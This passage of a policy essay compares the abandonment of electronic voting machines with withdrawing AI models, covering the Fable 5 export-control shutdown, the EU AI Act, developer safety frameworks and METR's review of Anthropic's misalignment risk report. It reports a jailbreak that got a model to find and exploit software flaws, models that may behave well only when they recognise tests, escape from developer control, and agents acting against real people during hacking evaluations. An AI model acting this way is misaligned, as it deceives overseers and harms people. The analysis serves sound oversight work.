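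That admission is close to the problem with voting machines, because the people responsible for a system conceded that they could no longer learn enough from their tests. But the reason Anthropic gave for withholding the model was its worry about what the model could clearly do in an attacker's hands, and it would have had that worry even with perfect tests.

Anthropic also meant the restriction to be temporary. It wanted to release models of this strength widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. In a later update on the project, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore give defenders a head start, but could not keep the ability from attackers for long.

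### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Two months later, Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough. On 9 June 2026 it released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

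The letter cited export control laws, including a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence services might use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported abilities gave this risk some factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not identify any military use that the models made possible.

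Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described these flaws as minor and already known. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested, including weaker ones from competitors, could produce the same demonstration.

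Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look harmless. But more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported its finding with the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and was available only to selected partners. The Council on Foreign Relations reports two other explanations. Some people thought the government was angry that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others saw the order as part of an existing quarrel over limits Anthropic wanted to place on the Pentagon's use of its models. The published documents do not show which explanation is right.

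The department had not consulted other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no interagency review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that if every company had to recall models over a single narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no company can prevent every jailbreak.

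The models returned in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, the version built for the public, apparently because the government trusted the organisations on its list. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had shut it off.

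The order had set no conditions for ending the restrictions, unlike the Irish commission's report or the Italian authority's decision. The terms emerged from daily talks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Blocked requests now went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of jailbreaks.

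Withdrawing these models did a kind of harm that cancelling electronic voting did not. The ability that makes them dangerous also helps defenders, and according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* and pointed out that the same government had been loosening its controls on sales of advanced chips to China.

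### Ways of taking a model out of use

The quickest change is usually to the instructions given to a model. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt in one night, but returning to the older version of the model took another day because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults across a huge service. A company can also only return to an earlier version if it has kept that version in working order.

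A company can disable one function, as xAI did with Grok's text replies, or send some requests to a different model. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users could therefore lose part of a model's behaviour while its name still appeared in the menu of available models.

Blocking a country is less exact. A service can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but the user can disguise that location by connecting through another country. The service also can't determine nationality from an address, which is why an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too.

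A company can also end access to a model only in part. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API, which lets other companies' software use a model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Four days later, Wu notes, OpenAI ended the API version that followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest fixed version still on offer dated from November 2024, so someone who moved to the API to keep GPT-4o would have found an earlier model than the one they had been talking to.

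All of these methods depend on the maker controlling the computers that run the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file of parameters and run it on their own equipment. The maker can take the file off its website and a government can forbid companies to offer it, but neither can delete the copies people already have. Owners of a copy can also retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. The classifiers that screened requests to Fable 5 ran separately from the model, and the owner of a downloaded model can leave such filters out. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned after the June order that action taken after a release may fail, particularly with open-source models.

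In Anthropic's tests of the Amazon jailbreak, one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's results was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. If the tests were right, the order stopped people from using Fable 5 for something they could still do with a model that no American recall could remove from use.

Keeping the parameters secret does not fully solve this. Harvard Law Review describes distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Shutting off the original afterwards does not remove what the copy has learned.

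Governments could withdraw voting machines much more easily than they can withdraw open-weight AI models. Once officials stopped accepting a machine's results, it could no longer harm an election, even if someone kept it in a garage. A government can likewise stop its own offices from using an open-weight model, because it decides which tools its procedures allow. But it has no such control over a criminal who uses the model to break into computers.

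### Danger, unreliability and opacity

The stated reasons for these decisions were mostly about what a model did or could do:

| System | Stated reason | Who decided | Time taken | Fallback | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Excessive flattery | OpenAI | Five days from first release to full reversal | The previous version | None for that version; new tests for later updates |
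| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2026 | Little use, newer models | OpenAI | Two weeks' notice | Newer models | None |
| Grok on X, 2025 | Antisemitic posts | xAI | 16 hours | Image replies for a time | Removal of the faulty instructions |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unlawful use of personal data, no age check | The data protection authority | About four weeks offline | None provided | Published conditions |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Ability to attack software | Anthropic | Withheld from general release | Older Claude models | Better safeguards |
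| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | US Commerce Department | 19 days offline for Fable 5 | Older Claude models | Negotiated with the government |

Citing the Dutch or German decision on voting machines to support withholding a model like Mythos Preview confuses two different problems. Critics faulted the Nedap machines because nobody could show whether they worked. Mythos Preview's maker was afraid to release it because it worked so well, and a model can be dangerous even if everyone can verify exactly what it does.

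GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's posts were closer to unreliability, since both systems behaved in ways their makers had not intended. But people could see the behaviour and the makers acted on it, so both systems are more like the MyCity chatbot than a paperless voting machine.

Opacity may have counted for so little partly because people can check much of what a chatbot produces. A programmer can run its code and a reader can look up a fact, but nobody can check a secret vote in this way. The comparison with voting machines is stronger where users cannot easily judge the answer, as with the personal advice many sought from GPT-4o.

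The comparison with electronic voting is also stronger for safeguards. Before Fable 5's release, government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses. Anthropic still thought someone would probably find one eventually. The testing could show that such a jailbreak was hard to find but could not show that none existed, just as the Irish tests could not rule out a hidden fault in the counting software.

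The US government accepted expert testing as sufficient for the return of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whereas Germany's Constitutional Court had not accepted official testing as sufficient for voting machines. Lutnick based his decision on his department's evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

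## Written rules for stopping an AI system

The US order against Fable 5 in June 2026 left open why it was necessary and how it would end. Rules written in advance can settle both questions, and they show what grounds governments and companies now accept for stopping an AI system. Most of these rules are about danger, and almost none use the German court's standard of public verifiability.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

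*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from organisations that already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. By these definitions, the Dutch decision on voting machines was mostly a recall, as was the shutdown of Fable 5.

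The Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), puts the first duty on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one for hiring, credit checks or policing, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, though providers of most stand-alone systems do this check themselves. A provider that later has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20). An organisation using the system must suspend it when it has reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Both duties apply even without a proven fault or an identified victim. Under such rules, the Dutch probation services would have had to correct or suspend OxRec at once, instead of pausing it seven months after the first findings.

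A national authority must also evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days (Article 79). If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system from its national market. The ban stands unless another member state or the European Commission objects within three months.

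Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk. The authority must order the company to remove that risk. The Dutch minister could have used such a power in 2006, when the Nedap machine met every legal requirement and he had to rely on ballot secrecy. But the authority must first find a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or some other public interest. The Act's transparency requirements would not fill this gap, because they mainly help the organisations that use high-risk systems to understand the output, and do not give every citizen a way to check it.

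The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93 it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger on a European scale. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

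### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

Many of these rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to August 2028. The delay includes the duties to correct or suspend a high-risk system, and Article 82 can have little effect until high-risk systems have to comply.

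The 2024 text exempted high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changed significantly, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. The algorithms that governments have used for years, which caused most of the known problems, would therefore be among the last to come under the rules.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a date the amendments did not change, as Tech Jacks Solutions noted. Since 2 December 2026, two more bans have covered AI systems that produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans can apply even if a system's maker did not intend such images, provided they are foreseeable and reproducible and the maker has no adequate safeguards. X restricted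 Grok's image function in January 2026 under public pressure, but a company in the same position would now have a legal duty to act.

The amendments also put the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with the power to withdraw or recall them. When a national authority asks the AI Office to intervene, it has four months to say whether it will, which is slow for software that a company can change overnight. For open-weight models, the amendments require only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the maker released the system. This is sensible, since no order can recall downloaded copies.

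### Voluntary access in the United States

The United States has no general law for stopping an AI model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and expressly created no licensing requirement. Such a framework lets officials examine a model but not stop it, so the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic that month. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework in early November. Developers therefore cannot know in advance which test results would lead the government to act.

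US state laws are mainly about disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the safety framework it published, so a promise in that framework to stop a system can have some legal force.

### What developers have promised

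The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach this level if, for example, it could break into many well-defended computer systems without human help. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI needs safeguards before release. An internal group of experts advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

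Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relies on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Once a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, an internal body has to approve the safety case before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also requires this approval before large-scale use by its own staff.

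Both frameworks deal mostly with models that are not yet public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was more explicit about released models. Under that policy, if Anthropic could not protect a model well enough, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model, substitute a weaker one, and restore the original once the protection was ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its general promise to stop unilaterally whenever safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy relies more on published risk reports.

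All three companies place the burden of proof on themselves before release, then judge for themselves whether they have met it. Written triggers also played little part in their recent halts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after models had misbehaved. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this and other recent steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

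### The proposals of November 2026

Companies have also suggested what the law should require. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that governments should ensure unsafe releases are "blocked or reversed", Axios reported. Reversing releases would cover models already in use. OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. It would not let the outside evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

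A confidential bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which Politico obtained in October, was much narrower than Amodei's essay. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the independent evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

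Safety campaigners complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, worried instead that the bill's threshold, based on the computing used in training, would eventually catch much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The campaigners had a good point about the word "imminent", because a government would have to show that disaster was close, which is very hard for a model that nobody knows how to test properly.

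*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out broader principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". Amodei wanted these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they would not be arbitrary or secretive. Companies that complied with the law could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness.

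He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would require no finding of fault and would end automatically unless an agency extended it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the shorter period to commercial pressure. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

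These delays may not achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would postpone it by two weeks. He estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. The figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they illustrate that stopping one activity for six weeks can delay progress by much less than six weeks.

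Lifland supports giving government the power to block models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because nobody can measure the risk well. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

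OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested measure was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations.

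Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push developers towards training methods it does not measure well. This objection is serious for any fixed limit, even though it comes from a rival with reasons to find fault, because a model that becomes more dangerous without its score changing can stay under the limit. Still, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic's October bill put it on the government.

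### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested how well a developer can prove that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) was low. It based this on claims that the models probably could not hide strong abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knew of was unlikely to do great harm, and that serious hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other protections would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong.

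One limitation Anthropic listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. The Dutch activists had described the same problem with trial votes on an altered voting machine.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence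 suggested, because of examples left out of the public version.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. From mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees and gave up its veto, but kept the right to redact. The new terms produced more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from competitors.

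A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Evaluators can report such a disagreement even if they have no power to act on it. Karpf had made this criticism in September in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), when Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf argued that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them.

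The Irish commission advised against the voting machines because nobody had shown that they would work. METR's October review would count against Anthropic by the same standard, since the reviewers thought the models were probably safe enough but found the proof inadequate.

It is less clear what Anthropic should have done instead. Ireland could use paper ballots, while an AI company's obvious fallback is its previous model. But METR had also found inadequate support for the February report's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). That risk is different from misalignment, but a strict burden of proof might have ruled out the older model too.

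The commission had also listed tests that would satisfy it. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. If the Irish burden of proof were applied to misalignment today, it could therefore amount to a ban until someone knows how to meet it. Lifland would accept such a ban for systems that could threaten humanity's survival. Amodei, by contrast, believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently".

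METR's reassurance will also weaken over time. It is based mainly on what the models of July 2026 could not do, so it provides little evidence about stronger ones.

### Triggers and burdens of proof compared

No rule in force clearly required Anthropic to stop because of METR's review. The Commission would need more than doubt about a company's evidence to demand measures against a systemic risk, and developers still decide whether they have met their own standards.

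| Rule | What triggers a stop | Who decides | Burden of proof | Route back to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider's duty (stand-alone systems from December 2027) | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | The provider | On the provider | Correct the system |
| AI Act, risky systems | A risk and a breach of the Act | National authority or AI Office | On the authority | Correct the system by the deadline |
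| AI Act, systems that comply | A risk despite compliance | National authority | On the authority | Remove the risk |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | A breach, or serious concern about a systemic risk | The Commission | On the Commission | Corrective measures or binding commitments |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | On the company, which needed a licence | A licence or negotiation |
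| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | "Critical" ability without specified safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | On OpenAI, which judges its own evidence | Adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A dangerous ability without an approved safety case | An internal body | On Google DeepMind, which judges its own evidence | An approved safety case |
| Amodei's proposed blocking power | Unacceptable risk to the public | The government | Not settled | A defined administrative process |
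| Amodei's proposed waiting period | A much stronger new model | The law, with an agency able to extend it | None | Automatic after 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
| Altman and Brockman's proposed limits | A model reaches an agreed level of ability | Developers, by agreement | On the developer | Proof of adequate safeguards |

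## Whether the comparison holds and what conditions it implies

The Netherlands withdrew voting machines that about nine in ten voters used, and Ireland gave up some 7,500 machines it had already bought. Nobody had proved that electronic voting had produced a wrong winner in any of the four countries. People often defend a doubtful system by arguing that too many people depend on it, that it has already cost too much, or that nobody has shown it to be wrong, but none of these arguments kept electronic voting in place.

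These cases are a more useful precedent for withdrawing some AI systems than others, because some uses of AI closely resemble machine voting and others have little in common with it.

### The case for the precedent

The best reason to withdraw a system without proof of a wrong result is that some systems never produce the evidence needed to prove one. If a government insists on proof, the systems that are hardest to check will stay in use longest. A system whose manufacturer keeps its software secret will also be less likely to be withdrawn than one whose software is published.

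The Irish commission avoided this problem by demanding proof from those who wanted to use the machines. It also gave little weight to past success. In its first full report, of December 2004, the Commission on Electronic Voting wrote that changes since the 2002 trials had produced "effectively a different system", so earlier experience could only suggest that the system was suitable. AI developers often change their models, so by the commission's reasoning, years of satisfactory use are weak evidence that a newly updated model is suitable.

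People may also underestimate how often governments give up a technology. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), a Verfassungsblog essay, argues that historians and the public remember the dangerous weapons that appeared and forget those nobody built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. Maas also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet computer network and a Japanese ban on firearms that lasted 250 years. He thinks there may be many more cases, because he could include only those with public records.

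Voting machines are not on Maas's list, although they would strengthen it. Most of his examples are weapons or projects that never came into general use, whereas the Dutch machines were a civilian technology that millions of people had used. Maas warns that later observers tend to assume an abandoned technology never worked. It would be easy to make this mistake about the Irish machines, since they ended up at a recycling company, but the Commission on Electronic Voting never found that the system would fail.

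Maas's list cannot show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the technologies that governments kept. He also finds that concern about risk was the real motive in only a few cases, and that cost, political infighting or instability often mattered more. Some of his cases are only delays. The electric car, for example, lost its market to petrol cars early in the twentieth century and has since returned.

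Maas does not think AI would be easy to restrain. In his view, past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI mostly lacks these features. Voting machines had only the second, because the state controlled elections. They were useful from the start, and most Dutch voters liked them. State control was therefore probably a major reason these countries could cancel electronic voting, and the precedent is weakest for AI systems that no single authority controls.

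### Where AI differs from voting machines

Paper ballots were ready in every country that cancelled electronic voting. Many AI systems have a comparable fallback, since caseworkers can still decide benefit claims and doctors can still read scans. There is no fallback for work that people never did, or could not do at the same speed, such as searching all the world's major software for security flaws. But keeping a fallback is partly a choice. Britain kept its ordinary polling stations open during its electronic voting trials. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers when it adopts AI software makes itself dependent on the software, and may later give that dependence as a reason to keep it.

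A government can stop AI in its own offices by order, as the Dutch government ended machine voting, but it has much less power over commercial models. New laws could close part of this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the government roughly the power over new models that election ministries had over new voting machines, but it would not help with open-weight models that are already public.

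When Germany stopped using voting machines, France gained nothing by keeping its own. But a developer that withdraws a leading AI model may lose customers to a competitor, and a government may fear that another country will get ahead. Maas reports that many people doubt restraint because stopping would leave the field to less careful developers. He hopes governments can do better, but agrees that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. The objection is sound for frontier models, and the voting cases don't answer it, but it is irrelevant to most public services. For example, no rival city benefited when Amsterdam dropped its tool for screening welfare applications.

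The German court required a count that ordinary citizens could check because elections have a special constitutional role in transferring power from the people to the state. A hospital's use of software to read a scan involves no such transfer, so the judgment does not automatically apply to medical AI.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had practical as well as constitutional reasons for ruling against the voting machines. It noted that software errors are hard to notice and can affect every machine at once. Both points apply equally to a program that assesses benefit claims. The Irish commission advised against the machines without relying on constitutional theory.

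Decisions about individuals are in one respect easier to check than elections. A woman who claims a benefit knows her own income, receives a decision and can appeal, whereas a voter cannot find out whether the machine counted her vote. Governments can therefore reasonably demand less of most AI systems than of voting machines, provided that people learn about the decision and have a realistic chance of challenging it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, many people who received debt letters could not tell whether they owed the money, which shows that a letter alone is not enough.

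The hardest objection to answer is that human decisions are opaque too. An official may not know why she believed one applicant and doubted another, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be wrong, so replacing software with people may only exchange one kind of opacity for another.

This is a good argument against demanding a complete explanation from an AI system when nobody demands one from a caseworker, but it is much weaker as an argument about finding mistakes. If two caseworkers reach different decisions on the same file, a supervisor can see that at least one of them is wrong. Copies of one program share its faults, so comparing them reveals much less. If caseworkers all follow the same bad rule or share the same prejudice, they lose this advantage, and the software may be no worse.

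It is therefore sensible to compare the system with its actual fallback, including the faults of both. According to The Irish Times's summary, the Irish commission's 2006 report made this comparison and favoured paper only moderately.

### Which uses of AI match

No use of AI matches machine voting in every respect, but public bodies that use software to make decisions about people come closest.

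| Use of AI | Can people notice errors? | Fallback | Who can stop it | Match with voting machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit decisions | Sometimes, if claimants can see and challenge them | Caseworkers | The public body | Close |
| Medical advice | Often late, because patients also get worse for other reasons | Doctors, for people who can reach one | A hospital, for its own tools; the maker or a regulator, for a public chatbot | Partial |
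| General assistants | Often, because users can test or look up many answers | Search engines, older models, other people | The maker, or a regulator | Weak |
| Frontier models | Often for what they can do, much less for hidden aims | Earlier models | The maker, or a government with the legal power | Weak for dangerous abilities, closer for claims that a model is safe |

Benefit systems that predict fraud resemble voting machines more than systems that calculate payments do. A caseworker can redo a calculation to check it, but if a fraud score is too low, the agency will probably not investigate that person and is unlikely to learn that the score was wrong. The agency sees its successes and false alarms but few of the cases it missed.

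Medical advice shows why the comparison must include what people would use if the system were withdrawn. A hospital with enough specialists can stop using a doubtful AI tool with little harm to its patients, but in a region without specialists, stopping might leave patients with no one to read their scans. A hospital can also compare patients treated with and without the tool, which takes time but can reveal errors that no single patient would notice. Ballot secrecy prevents election officials from checking votes in a similar way.

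It makes little sense to judge a general assistant as a whole, because the same model may help one person with a recipe and another with a decision about medication. Stopping a single use, as X did when it restricted Grok's editing of photographs, fits the German judgment better than withdrawing the entire model, because that judgment was about vote-counting machines and did not affect computers elsewhere in government.

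The voting cases have little bearing on the fear that a frontier model could help attackers. They are more relevant to the fear that it has hidden aims, which good behaviour in tests does not rule out. But the objections about state control and competition are also strongest for frontier models. The voting cases therefore give good reason for caution about these models, but very little guidance on how to stop them.

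### Conditions for withdrawal

The reasons behind the four voting decisions suggest when a government or company should withdraw an AI system without waiting for proof of a wrong result:

- a mistake could do serious or irreversible harm
- people would probably not notice the mistake for a long time
- one fault would affect every copy of the system
- an adequate fallback exists and still works

Whoever withdraws the system should also say what would allow it to return.

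None of these conditions is enough alone. A program that recommends films may be impossible to check, but its mistakes matter little. A faulty autopilot can kill people, but a crash leads to an investigation. A system that meets all four conditions may still be accurate, but the argument for withdrawal is that if it is not, nobody will find out in time.

The conditions don't specify who must be able to check a system's results. The German standard of public verifiability would be too strict for most AI, since few people can check a radiologist's reading of a scan either. Checks by independent experts with full access would usually be enough, as long as people can also see and correct the facts a system uses about them. Public verifiability makes sense when a whole population has to accept a result that many dislike, as in an election.

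A fallback can be worse than the system it replaces, as long as a temporary return to it would do less harm than an undiscovered fault. It also has to exist in practice, with trained staff and a budget, and the only sure way to know that it does is to use it from time to time.

The German court also held that parliament had to decide whether to allow voting machines and on what basic terms, but could leave the technical details to a ministry because the technology kept changing. The same division would suit AI. Legislators could set the grounds for withdrawal in law, and a regulator could revise the tests as models change.

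For the election that had already taken place, the court followed the rule that a remedy may go only as far as the error requires. Applied to AI, this rule favours stopping one function rather than the whole system when doing so is enough to remove the danger.

A process for reinstating a withdrawn system is useful only if its tests could also keep the system out of use. In February 2005, Ireland's environment minister said the tests planned after the commission's first reports were meant "to demonstrate to the commission and the public" that the system the government had chosen was suitable, according to the Oireachtas record. By then an act of parliament had confirmed electronic voting as government policy. A department that has already decided a system is suitable may still test it honestly, but someone else should judge the results.

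A recent pause in AI testing had clearer terms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people during a test of their hacking abilities. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they ran, and a review of how it designed them. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the changes were in place and most testing could resume. The pause lasted weeks, whereas Ireland's lasted five years. But AISI set its own conditions, judged for itself whether it had met them, and had to stop only its own work.

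### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these conditions affect each other. Suppose an agency's AI system is worth 1 unit more than its fallback in each period, and the agency plans to use it for 20 periods, for a total benefit of 20 units. There is a 10 per cent chance that the system has had a hidden fault from the start. Such a fault causes a loss of 30 units per period until someone finds it, after which the agency repairs it and keeps using the system.

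If the agency finds half of the remaining faults in each period, a fault lasts about two periods on average (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) and causes harm of about 60. Since the chance of a fault is 10 per cent, the expected harm is about 6. This is less than the benefit of 20, so the agency should keep the system.

If the checks find only 2 per cent of the remaining faults in each period, a fault lasts for 16.6 of the 20 periods on average. The expected harm rises to about 50, and the agency should withdraw the system. The two cases differ only in the checks, since the software and its chance of a fault are the same in both.

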